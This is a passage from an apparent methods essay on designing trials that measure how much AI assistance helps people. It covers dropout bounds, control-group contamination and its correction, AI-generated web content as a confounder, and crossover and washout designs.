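Swapping the zeros and hundreds gives an upper limit of +15.7. Because of dropout alone, the procedure could have done considerable harm or good.

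The economist David Lee proposed narrower bounds, which here also require assuming that the procedure stopped some pairs from finishing but never enabled a pair to finish who otherwise would not have. The 93 control documents then include about 22 from pairs who would have failed to finish under the procedure. Nobody knows which 22, so the researcher removes the 22 lowest-scoring control documents and compares the groups, then puts them back, removes the 22 highest-scoring ones and compares them again. If the remaining 71 documents average 70 in one case and 60 in the other, the effect lies between 0 and 10 points. This range applies only to pairs who would have finished either way.

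In a trial where people give up because they have no AI, the researcher would trim the AI group instead. For METR's earlier trial, this would mean removing only two or three of the 136 AI tasks, leaving aside tasks that developers dropped deliberately. Manski's method suits this kind of trial less well because, while a score cannot exceed 100, an unfinished task could have taken any length of time. The bounds therefore have no limit on one side unless the researchers stop everyone after a set number of hours.

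### Using people who still do not use AI

Few experienced developers still work without AI, so it is hard to recruit a control group from people who don't use it. Of the 16 developers in METR's earlier trial, 93% had used tools like ChatGPT before it began. At that rate, a researcher in early 2025 would have had to screen more than 200 developers to find 16 who had not. Estimates of the share of developers who still use no AI vary across 2026 surveys, but the highest is about a fifth.

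Non-users are still common in the wider workforce and on some campuses, but they cluster in particular industries and subjects. A comparison of all users with all non-users would therefore largely compare technology and finance with other kinds of work, or one field of study with another.

A researcher can compare people within one occupation or subject and adjust for age, experience and past results, but this does not account for why otherwise similar people made different choices about AI. One programmer may avoid AI because they are fast enough without it, and a control group full of such people would make AI look less useful than it is. Another may avoid all new tools, including those unrelated to AI, and a group of these people would make AI look more useful than it is. An employer's ban is a better reason for the researcher because it does not depend on the individual programmer, but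 employers that ban AI may differ from others in what they build and whom they hire.

Researchers can also infer more now from the fact that someone doesn't use AI. In 2023, an employee who did not use AI at work was typical. A programmer who still avoids it at the end of 2026 is making an unusual choice, and the reasons for it may well affect their work.

Researchers can learn more from non-users by recruiting them and giving AI to a randomly chosen half than by using them as a ready-made control group. The comparison between the halves is fair, and it is useful to an employer who is about to introduce AI to staff who have avoided it so far. The result applies to late adopters in their first days or weeks with the tool. It would be weak evidence about the developers who turned METR down, who had built their working habits around AI and expected to lose the most without it.

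## Keeping the control group off AI and correcting for leaks

People who agree to work without AI sometimes use it. In one 2025 trial, novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory with computers that could not reach a chatbot, and about 5% of the control group admitted to using AI anyway. In another trial, researchers told adults not to leave a web page while they worked online for about 20 minutes, and an estimated 13% of the control group used AI.

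### A laboratory and a web page

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial run by the research organisation Active Site to find out whether AI helps beginners with practical biology. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the 76 controls could use only the internet. Both groups attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, in separate rooms.

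Participants went online with laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. The researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, both on these devices and on the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post in them, so nobody could ask an outsider for help. Participants were not supposed to study the subject between sessions. Before randomisation, everyone took the same four-hour course in using AI, so the course itself could not create a difference between the groups. One drawback was that the control group also learned to use AI shortly before losing access to it.

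In an exit survey, four of the 76 controls said they had occasionally used AI for help, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five controls (6.6%) completed the sequence of three core tasks that was the main outcome.

This is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%, but there were only nine completions in total. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates therefore runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI could have cut completion by three quarters or more than doubled it. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among everyone randomised. As far as anyone can tell, the control group mostly stayed off AI, but the tasks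 were so hard that too few people completed them to give a clear answer.

The online trial in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* had the opposite problem. In it, 1,174 Argentine adults answered an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. The AI group had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers told everyone not to consult outside sources, and anyone who left the page saw a warning, but 31% of controls still left, compared with 19% of the AI group. The controls had a good reason to cheat, since the best answers earned a gift card worth about $18, more than 15 hours' pay at Argentina's minimum wage.

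### What minute-by-minute snapshots miss

Leaving a page doesn't prove that someone used AI, so the researchers also saved a snapshot of every answer each minute. They applied two tests to the controls who had left. The first flagged direct signs of AI, such as emojis, bullet points or stray pieces of a chatbot conversation, and identified 6% of the control group. The second flagged anyone whose answer grew by more than 75 words between one snapshot and the next, which raised the total to 13%.

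The second test works because people who paste text add it all at once. In the AI group, the median largest jump was 198 words among those who used the assistant and 28 among those who didn't. Snapshots also show more than the final answer does, because pasting a chatbot's text leaves a jump even if the person then rewrites it.

Neither test can catch a participant who consults a chatbot on a phone without leaving the page, or one who leaves, reads the chatbot's diagnosis and types it up in their own words. The word-count test also misses some pasting. The researchers set its limit at 75 words because a quarter of the AI group's users fell below it. That test alone flagged 12% of controls, so if secret users pasted as much as permitted ones, the true share of controls using AI would be 12 / 0.75, or 16%. Secret users have more reason to disguise what they do, which would make the share higher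 still. But the test would also wrongly flag an honest participant who drafted the answer in a word processor. Overall, 13% is more likely to be too low than too high.

The 5% in the laboratory trial is what participants admitted, and the 13% online is what researchers detected, so the difference is only a rough guide to how well blocking works.

### Safeguards and what gets past them

Paskov and colleagues list most of the available safeguards. Kelly and colleagues add screen recordings and randomising whole groups. Each safeguard leaves participants some way to use AI or creates a new problem.

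| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking on devices and networks | Stops use on study equipment | Personal phones, evenings at home, tools missing from the blocklist |
| Supervision or screen recording | Deters and detects use during sessions | Use after sessions; people may work differently when watched |
| Separate rooms, sites or schedules | Limits contact between groups | Friends who meet afterwards; differences between the sites |
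| Randomising whole classes or teams | Puts people who share work in the same group | Private use of AI; a need for many more participants |
| Amnesty questions | Reveal use that nobody observed | People who forget, fear a penalty or don't think of a tool as AI |
| Pay that doesn't depend on results | Removes a reason to cheat | Less reason to do the task well |

Blocking becomes less effective as a study gets longer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that controls may use commercial chatbots "after hours", which no laboratory firewall can prevent. Active Site's participants were under its control for only four hours a day, and the AI they could use at home kept improving. One of the trial's organisers notes in a post for METR that four frontier models launched while it was running. The post puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, so few researchers could copy its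 arrangements for a study of office work.

Incentives are hard to get right, particularly in research on misuse. A real attacker would be highly motivated, so researchers want to pay participants for good results. But as Paskov and colleagues point out, this also encourages the control group to cheat by using AI. One compromise is to pay for results only on supervised work, where cheating is hardest.

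An amnesty question invites participants to admit to using AI without a penalty. Researchers should ask it after settling everyone's pay, and should name specific tools, including writing aids and search summaries. They can also make the answers deniable. Each control participant tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 56% say yes, the estimated share who used AI is 2 × (56% − 50%), or 12%, and no one's "yes" shows that they used AI. But the coin adds a lot of noise, so the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points with Active Site's 76 controls and 8 points with the online trial's 612.

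Randomising whole classes mainly protects against spillover between pupils, but it reduces the trial's precision because classmates' results resemble each other. For a trial with 20 classes of 25 pupils and a similarity, ρ, of 0.2, the formula in the previous section gives an effective sample size of 500 / (1 + 24 × 0.2), or about 86 independent pupils.

### Controls who try harder or give up

Controls who never use AI can still distort a result if going without it changes how hard they try. Kelly and colleagues call the extra effort compensatory rivalry and the loss of effort resentful demoralisation. In the consultancy example, analysts average 71 with the assistant and 65 without it. If rivalry raises the control average by 2 points, the apparent uplift falls from 6 to 4. If demoralisation lowers the control average by 2 points, the apparent uplift rises to 8.

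Researchers can check for this by measuring effort. Active Site's participants rated their effort, frustration and performance on a standard questionnaire, and the two groups gave similar answers throughout. This is somewhat reassuring, but someone who has half given up may still sincerely describe the work as tiring. The controls also felt increasingly deprived of AI. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people in the AI group became less convinced that it had.

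Behavior can be more informative than self-ratings. In the online trial, 66% of controls and 64% of the AI group finished, so there was no sign of controls quitting in frustration. Time spent is harder to interpret. Less educated controls took about a minute longer than their counterparts with AI, but they may have been trying harder or finding the task more difficult.

Kelly and colleagues suggest giving controls access to the AI after the study. The online trial offered them a look at the assistant once they had finished, and 62% were interested. The offer can reduce resentment during the task only if participants know about it beforehand, but telling them also reveals what they are missing.

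### From the effect of access to the effect of use

Deleting the data of controls who have used AI can make the error worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five of the consultancy's control analysts secretly uses the assistant. These analysts are weaker writers who would average 55 without it, while the others average 67.5. The assistant adds 6 points for everyone.

The control average is then 0.2 × 61 + 0.8 × 67.5 = 66.2. The AI group averages 71, so the difference is 4.8 points. Deleting the secret users raises the control average to 67.5 and shrinks the difference to 3.5, further from the true 6. The AI group contains just as many of these weaker writers, but the researcher can't identify and delete them. If the secret users were unusually strong writers, deleting them could make the estimate too high.

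The safer starting point is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as assigned, regardless of what people used. Here it is 4.8 points. This is a fair estimate of the effect of offering the assistant under the trial's imperfect rules, but it understates the effect of using it.

To estimate the effect of use, imagine that participants come in three kinds. Always-users will use AI whichever group they are in, never-users won't use it in either, and compliers use it only if they are in the AI group. Assume that nobody does the reverse of what their assignment suggests. Randomisation gives both groups the same mix on average, so:

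use in the control group = share of always-users

use in the AI group = share of always-users + share of compliers

The difference in use is therefore the share of compliers. Always-users have AI in both groups and never-users have it in neither, so if being in one group or the other affects results only through AI use, neither kind contributes to the difference in results. All of it comes from the compliers:

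intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × complier effect

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / (use in the AI group − use in the control group)

For the consultancy, this gives 4.8 / (1 − 0.2) = 6, the right answer. The researcher needs to know only how many people in each group used AI, not which ones, so a deniable amnesty question can be enough.

In the online trial, the less educated group consisted of people who had completed less than half of a degree or other course after secondary school. Access to AI raised their scores by 1.242 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores of less educated controls varied. Of those with access, 81% used the assistant, compared with an estimated 11% of controls. The researchers reported only the effect of access, but their figures imply a complier effect of

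1.242 / (0.81 − 0.11) = 1.77 standard deviations.

If 25% of these controls had actually used AI, the estimate would be 1.242 / (0.81 − 0.25), or 2.22. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 1.53 to 2.02 around the first estimate, so uncertainty about who cheated may matter more here than the number of participants.

It matters less for the trial's main finding, that AI helped less educated people more. For the more educated, the complier effect is 0.834 / (0.86 − 0.15), or 1.17. Secret use among more educated controls would have to be 39%, rather than the estimated 15%, to raise that group's effect to 1.77.

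The correction hardly changes Active Site's result. If everyone in the AI group and 5% of controls used AI, a difference of −1.4 percentage points becomes −1.5. Even if half of the controls had used AI, it would be −2.8. The correction divides the effect by the difference in AI use between the groups, which can make the effect larger but can't change its direction. If the assumptions hold, contamination therefore can't explain why the AI group did slightly worse, although chance easily can.

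### The cost in participants

Dividing restores the size of the effect but not the lost precision. Contamination shrinks the difference between the groups while people's scores vary about as much as before. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs approximately

n = 15.7 / (d × E)²

participants per group, where E is the complier effect in standard deviations and d is the difference in use. If E is 0.3, the numbers are as follows.

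| Difference in use | Expected difference between groups | Participants per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.30 | 175 |
| 90 points | 0.27 | 216 |
| 70 points | 0.21 | 356 |
| 50 points | 0.15 | 698 |

A 70-point difference in AI use between the groups, as in the online trial, roughly doubles the sample needed, because 1 / 0.7² is about 2.04. People in the AI group who ignore the assistant reduce this difference as much as the same share of controls who use one. Non-use in the AI group was the larger problem in the online trial, where 19% of the less educated participants with access never used the assistant.

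The same calculation helps a researcher decide whether to randomise whole classes. In the example of 20 classes, doing so multiplied the required sample by 5.8. Contamination increases the sample by the same factor when the difference in AI use between the groups falls to 1/√5.8, or about 42 percentage points. If the difference stays above that, randomising individual pupils and correcting the result needs fewer participants. But this applies only to contamination from pupils who use AI themselves. If the main worry is pupils sharing AI-written notes, randomising whole classes is still better, because the correction doesn't deal with spillover.

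### When the correction fails

The formula's estimate depends on measuring use accurately in both groups. Undetected use by controls makes the complier effect look too small, as the change from 1.77 to 2.22 shows, while undetected use in the AI group makes it look too large. The online trial counted people with access as users only if they messaged the assistant provided, but some of those who left the page may have used a different chatbot. If true use among the less educated was 86% instead of 81%, the complier effect would be 1.66.

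"Use" also covers very different amounts of help. Active Site's AI group ranged from people who barely used the models to one who exchanged 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) with them. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to define compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Such a threshold is useful for describing behaviour but is a poor basis for this formula's denominator. Someone who uses AI for half of the tasks may benefit a great deal but still count as a non-user, and the formula would attribute that benefit to the people above the threshold.

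Controls who cheat may also use a different tool from the AI group's. The AI group in the online trial had GPT-4.1, whereas a control who cheated could choose any chatbot, including newer ones. Suppose that a third of the consultancy's analysts are always-users, that everyone else complies, and that the firm's assistant adds 6 points but the one the always-users turn to secretly adds 9. The control average is then 65 + 9/3 = 68 and the AI group's is 71, so the formula gives 3 / (2/3) = 4.5 instead of 6. If the secret assistant added only 3 points, the formula would give 7.5. The second case could arise in misuse research. Active Site gave its AI group models without the usual safety filters, and a control at home would probably have had a version that refused more questions.

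Spillover may leave no recorded use to correct for. If controls never open an assistant but gain 2 points from colleagues' AI-assisted drafts, they average 67 instead of 65, and the difference between the groups is 4 instead of 6. Use is 100% in one group and 0% in the other, so the formula divides by 1 and the estimate stays at 4. Web pages written with AI cause the same problem. Rivalry and discouragement also make the formula give wrong estimates, because they change results without changing use.

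Even when estimated correctly, the complier effect applies only to compliers. In the online trial, an estimated 70% of the less educated group were compliers, 11% were always-users and 19% were never-users. People who break the rules to get AI may gain the most from it, and people who ignore a free assistant may be those who would gain the least, but the trial can't show whether either is true. Stricter enforcement, as in a laboratory, turns some always-users into compliers, so two flawless trials of the same assistant can find different complier effects.

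### What researchers should disclose

Kelly and colleagues want the intention-to-treat effect reported as the main result and the complier effect as a check on it. This is the right order, because both depend on randomisation but the complier effect also depends on assumptions about cheating. Researchers should report the share of people who used AI in each group, explain how they measured it, and repeat the calculation for higher rates of undetected use. If they exclude anyone for breaking the rules, they should state how many and why, and also show the result with those people included.

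Labels such as "per protocol", which usually means an analysis of participants who followed the rules, also need an explanation. Active Site's per-protocol group consisted mostly of people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. They did not have to stay off AI to qualify, so the group could have included a control who used a chatbot every evening. On one task, the AI group's lead was statistically significant in the per-protocol analysis (80% to 63%) but not among everyone randomised (69% to 55%).

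*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends reporting the steps taken against contamination, any notable cases of it, and how they may have affected the results. It would also help to know which AI systems the control group could access outside the study, whether members of the two groups knew each other, and whether the groups differed in effort or dropout. Developers sometimes have to keep the tasks in a biological trial secret, but they can publish all of this without revealing the tasks. Researchers who did not measure AI use in the control group should say so, because readers may otherwise assume there was none.

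## Giving the control group an internet without AI

Blocking chatbots stops control participants from asking an AI for help, but it doesn't give them the internet as it was in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, AI has written or edited many of the linked pages, and programmers ask each other far fewer questions in public. In Active Site's laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues blocked both chatbots and the AI answers in search results, but their control group still used the web of summer 2025. That web is too recent for a study that needs an earlier baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

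### AI answers above the search results

Google calls these answers AI Overviews, and how often people see them depends heavily on what they search for. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found an overview on about 18% of Google searches in a user panel's browsing records from March 2025. Agarwal and Sen recorded the searches of about 1,000 Americans in January and February 2026 for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), and Google produced an overview for about 42% of them.

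When researchers choose the queries themselves, the share that produce an AI overview ranges from 14% to 97%. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used an automated browser to enter 55,393 trending queries in March and April and got an overview for 13.7%. But half of those queries were about sport, and only 8% were questions. The rate was 64.7% for questions and 84.3% for those beginning with "how". *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) tried 499 English queries and got overviews for 97%.

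Someone teaching themselves a laboratory technique will probably ask a lot of "how" questions, so if a trial leaves AI overviews on, its control group may see them most of the time. They could appear less often in misuse research, because Google says it holds them back on dangerous topics.

The overviews usually agree with the pages they cite. Xu and colleagues had a language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and check each one against the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims and conflicted with 4%, and the other 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. Support from a cited page doesn't prove that a claim is true, but the cited sites scored higher for credibility than the ordinary first-page results.

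### AI-written pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text by August 2026, though the share varies a lot between kinds of page. The estimate comes from running two AI detectors on 5.1 million pages and correcting for the detectors' errors. The pages were sampled from 71 snapshots of the web that the non-profit Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026.

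| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Sites most central to the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Sites least central to it | 27.5% |

A control participant who sticks to university pages will therefore read much less AI text than one who clicks on small commercial sites.

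Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and one of the same detectors in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, but they found a share of only 10% among English-language pages in July 2026. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. Their employer, the Pew Research Center, notes that another team also found 35% for newly published websites in the Internet Archive.

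Detector errors explain only a little of the gap between 10% and 33%. If a detector's errors are known, the standard correction is

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021, when the web contained almost no AI text, so its false-positive rate is about 1%. It caught 72% of AI text in English on one benchmark. The corrected share is (10 − 1) / (72 − 1), or about 13%. It would be 33% only if the detector caught just 28% of AI pages. Visokay and colleagues probably used a more sensitive setting that catches more lightly edited text, since their detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. Both teams find a steep rise, but its size depends on how much AI editing a page needs to count as "AI-written".

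*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) measured what a search engine shows people, which neither of the earlier figures does. The study classified the sites in Bing's results for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, using 15 pages from each site. For 44% of the questions, at least one of the top ten results came from a site with mostly AI-written text. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others.

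That estimate is a minimum, because free detectors miss sites made with newer AI tools. He and Govindan's method wrongly flagged about 0.1% of human-written test sites and missed about 1.5% of AI-written ones. But after the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, the method missed all 67 sites they made with it. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a smaller test, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free one.

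### Fewer people answering questions

Programmers posted 17,938 questions on Stack Overflow in December 2024 and 3,314 in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. The July 2026 count was 99.3% below the March 2014 peak. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the decline began long before generative AI, so AI can't explain all of it.

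Easy questions have declined fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

People who still post questions may wait longer for answers. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) found that on a smaller site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer rose from a low of 3.4 hours to 12.8. Here too, part of the decline came before AI assistants were widely used, since the share of accepted answers that came from the site's most experienced members had already dropped from 54% in 2020 to 11% in 2022.

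Reddit's advice communities did not shrink in the same way. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 of them with 90 hobby communities and ruled out a fall in posts of more than 3.4%. It also repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found "effects" as large as those in published studies, which suggests that some of those studies mistook older trends for the effect of AI. But its main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots.

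A drop in new questions affects a control group less than these figures suggest, because the old answers are mostly still online. Someone learning a technique from 2010 can still read what people wrote about it in 2015. Slower replies could not affect Active Site's participants, who were not allowed to post. The decline matters more when participants are allowed to ask questions, or when the task involves software so new that few people have discussed it in public.

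### Which way the error runs

Suppose 30% of people with AI complete a task, compared with 20% of people using the web of 2022, an uplift of 10 percentage points. If AI-written guides raise the control group's completion rate to 25%, the measured uplift shrinks to 5 points. If the controls get stuck on a problem that nobody has answered online and only 15% finish, the measured uplift grows to 15 points. Both cases assume that the AI group stays at 30% because its members ask the model instead of searching.

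Misuse researchers should worry more about the first case, because it makes a model look safer than it is relative to the older web. It is also more likely when a task relies on long-established knowledge, because the old forum answers remain and AI-written explanations add to them. AI text also doesn't seem to have made the web much less reliable. infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026) quotes a study that found no statistically significant evidence of a fall in factual accuracy. But one wrong step can ruin a laboratory procedure, so an average for the whole web is only modestly reassuring.

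### Five ways to change or record what controls see

**Switching off search summaries** is the easiest change. Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension that deleted each overview and moved the other results up, and participants generally did not notice. The results page looks as it did in 2022 but links to pages from 2026, so the condition as a whole is artificial. Participants may also undo the change on their own computers. In another arm, which sent every search to Google's conversational AI Mode, many people installed other extensions to escape it.

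**Restricting search results by date** is a poor way to recreate the past internet. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Some publishers had updated old pages, some pages displayed links to recent news, and some had the wrong date. With cutoffs in 2021 or 2022, the years a researcher would choose to avoid ChatGPT, 46% of pages contained later information.

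The leak would probably be smaller for laboratory methods than for news, and a later update isn't necessarily written by AI. But even with a perfect date filter, the search engine would still use today's ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" that is limited to dates before 2022 but brings up articles about conflict in the Middle East. Participants would see old pages in an order that reflects later events.

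**Archived copies of the web** come closest to recreating the past because the text is actually old. El Lahib and colleagues recommend them but did not test them. The archives are hard to search because they don't include the Google of 2022. Researchers can build their own search engine, but it may be worse than Google and so put the controls at a disadvantage. They can also let today's Google rank the results and show only archived copies, but this brings back the ranking problem. A text-only archive would also exclude YouTube, which both groups in Active Site's trial named as their most helpful resource.

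**An offline library** avoids these problems by giving everyone the same textbooks, manuals, videos and saved forum pages, all from before late 2022. Other researchers can then repeat the trial with identical materials. But this is closer to an open-book exam than to the internet of any year, and the researchers' choice of materials determines how well the controls do. Participants hardly have to search if the library contains little besides the right protocol, and they may be unable to complete the task if the protocol is missing.

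**Logging every page** leaves the web as it is and records what participants read. *SearchLog* (2026) describes a browser extension that captures searches in laboratory studies and can also log pages. Researchers should save the full text, because pages change and detectors improve. If a participant opens 100 pages, 25 of them AI-written, a detector that catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of the rest will flag 18 of the AI-written pages and about three others. That is accurate enough to compare groups, but not to decide whether a particular page is AI-written. A free detector may miss most text from the newest models. A log also can't show how the participant would have done without the AI-written pages.

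### A trial that would measure the difference

No published trial appears to have compared how well people perform a task on today's web and on an older one. Agarwal and Sen's experiment comes closest because it randomly assigned people to search with or without AI overviews. The overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, but removing them did not change how people rated their searches. The experiment did not test whether people completed tasks better with or without them.

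El Lahib and colleagues measured performance, but their forecaster was a language model. With pages from before the cutoff, its average squared error was 0.24, about what it would get by answering 50% every time. With pages that leaked major information from after the cutoff, the error fell to 0.11. So the choice of pages can greatly affect accuracy, at least when some of them contain the answer.

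A direct test would randomly assign people to three groups: one with AI and today's web, one with today's web but all AI tools blocked, and one with a web frozen before late 2022. If their completion rates were, hypothetically, 30%, 25% and 20%, the AI group would lead the frozen-web group by 10 points, with 5 due to AI and 5 due to changes in the web. If the frozen-web group instead did better than the group with AI blocked, the changes in the web would be hurting controls who use today's web.

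The two groups without AI should use the same search software, one searching a snapshot of the web from autumn 2022 and the other a current snapshot. Otherwise, a worse search tool could make the old web look worse than it was. Each group would also need video from the same period as its snapshot.

Comparing the two webs would probably require far more people than the comparison with AI. By the formula in the previous section, a trial needs about 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but 1,570 to detect one of 0.1. At Active Site's cost of about $12,000 per participant, three groups of 1,570 would cost about $57 million, so short written tasks would be more realistic than weeks in a laboratory.

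The tasks should also require nothing that people learned after 2022, or the frozen-web group will fail because it lacks recent facts, not because it lacks AI. This rules out questions about new software, where the decline of forums probably hurts controls most. Those questions would need the web as it would have been in 2026 without AI assistants, which no archive contains. Stack Overflow might have been less active on that web than it was in 2022, since the site had already been shrinking for years.

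## Washout periods and crossover designs

An archived web removes AI from a control group's surroundings, but the people searching it may already have used AI for years. When an earlier treatment could distort a drug trial, medical researchers stop the treatment and wait for its effects to fade. They call this wait a washout, and they call any effect that lasts into the next period carryover.

The length of a washout period usually depends on how fast the body clears the drug. If half of the drug disappears every 12 hours, about 3% is left after five half-lives, or two and a half days. But a drug's effect can outlast the drug. *Recommendations for a Complete Reporting of Statistical Methods in Veterinary Pharmacology* suggests that the half-life of the effect may then be the better guide.

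Stopping all treatment can also harm patients, as *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* points out. Some researchers therefore switch treatments without a gap and ignore the first results after each switch. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* warns that this "analytic washout" requires untestable assumptions about how long carryover lasts. The same difficulty applies to AI, because nobody has measured a half-life for the habits and skills people form by using it.

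### The two-period crossover

Washouts are most common in crossover trials, in which everyone works under both conditions. Suppose the consultancy randomly assigns half its analysts to use the assistant in week 1 and work without it in week 2, while the other half do the reverse. This design compares each analyst's work with the assistant to their own work without it, so differences between strong and weak writers matter much less.

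*Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that a crossover can match the precision of a two-group trial with half the participants, or fewer if each person's two scores are positively correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as the two-group trial. With a ρ of 0.6, a crossover with 70 people would match a two-group trial with 350. This helps when few people will agree to work without AI.

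The drawback of a crossover design is carryover. Let μ be the average unassisted score in week 1, p the change in score due to practice from week 1 to week 2, and τ the true effect of the assistant. Let c₁ be the carryover from a week with AI into a week without it, and c₀ the carryover from a week without AI into a week with it.

| Order | Week 1 | Week 2 | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
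| AI first | μ + τ | μ + p + c₁ | τ − p − c₁ |
| AI second | μ | μ + p + τ + c₀ | τ + p + c₀ |

The trial's estimate is the average of the last column:

estimate = τ − (c₁ − c₀)/2

Practice cancels out because it helps the unassisted score in one order and the assisted score in the other. Carryover cancels out only if it is the same in both directions. Otherwise the estimate equals the true effect minus half the difference in carryover.

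In an invented example, analysts new to AI score 60 on average without the assistant. Using it adds 10 points, and practice adds 3 points in week 2. A week of relying on AI lowers the next week's unassisted scores by 4 points, while a week without AI has no lasting effect.

| Order | Week 1 | Week 2 | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 70 | 59 | 11 |
| AI second | 60 | 73 | 13 |

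The estimate is 12 points, 2 more than the true effect. If the analysts had instead learned something from the assistant and this had raised their later unassisted scores by 4 points, the estimate would be 8.

A long enough washout between the two weeks would remove this error, but medical researchers don't always show that their washout was long enough. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* reviewed 36 trials and found no evidence that any had controlled for carryover. Only six gave any reason to think the carryover was small. METR's trials of software developers have a similar risk, because the developers switched between working with and without AI from one task to the next.

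### Why researchers shouldn't test for carryover first

Researchers can look for carryover by adding up each person's two scores. In the example, the totals average 129 for the analysts who had AI first and 133 for the others. The difference, −4, equals c₁ − c₀.

In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed using this test to choose the analysis. If the carryover is not significant, researchers use both weeks. If it is, they discard week 2 and compare the groups in week 1, which in the example gives the correct answer, 70 − 60 = 10. This procedure fails for two reasons.

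The test often misses carryover because it compares different people with each other, which loses the main advantage of a crossover. In a trial with 70 analysts, a standard deviation of 15 in scores, and a ρ of 0.6, the test would detect the 4-point carryover only about one time in six at the 10% significance level often used for it.

The test can also mislead researchers when there is no carryover. If the stronger analysts are assigned by chance to the group that has AI first, that group's totals are higher, which looks like carryover. Its week 1 scores are also higher, which makes the assistant look better than it is. The researchers then discard the week 2 data, which would have corrected the error because the same analysts worked without AI that week. With a ρ of 0.6, a useless assistant would appear to have a significant effect about 8.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

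P. R. Freeman showed in 1989 that the two-stage procedure's error rate is much higher when carryover does exist, and that larger samples make the problem worse. Freeman concluded that the procedure is "too potentially misleading to be of practical use". In *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, Senn (2022) reported that researchers were still using it. Researchers should instead choose the analysis before seeing the data, and avoid a crossover if they expect carryover to differ between the two conditions.

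### Carryover from before the trial

The example assumed that the analysts were new to AI. Suppose instead that they had used it every day until the trial began. The analysts who have AI second would then also lose 4 points, because their unassisted first week would follow AI use.

| Order | Week 1 | Week 2 | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 70 | 59 | 11 |
| AI second | 56 | 73 | 17 |

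The estimate rises from 12 to 14, and the error doubles from 2 points to 4. Discarding week 2 no longer helps, because the week 1 comparison also gives 14. The test for carryover does not detect it, because both groups' totals now average 129. The test can detect carryover only if it differs between the groups, and in this trial carryover lowers every unassisted score.

No ordering of the two weeks can fix this, because randomisation balances past AI use between the groups without removing its effects.

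The right number depends on the comparison. A manager planning for a week without AI needs to know the 14, and a washout would make the estimate wrong for that purpose. The right number is 10 when the comparison is with people who never came to rely on AI.

### What fades, what people relearn and what they never learned

A washout can work only if the effects of past AI use go away when people stop. Some probably do. A person who reaches for a chatbot out of habit, or no longer knows where the firm keeps its templates, may adjust within days. But a lapsed skill comes back only with practice, so an analyst who spends a month's washout on holiday may return no better at writing without AI. Other analysts trained with AI and never learned to write reports unaided, so they have no earlier skill for a washout to restore.

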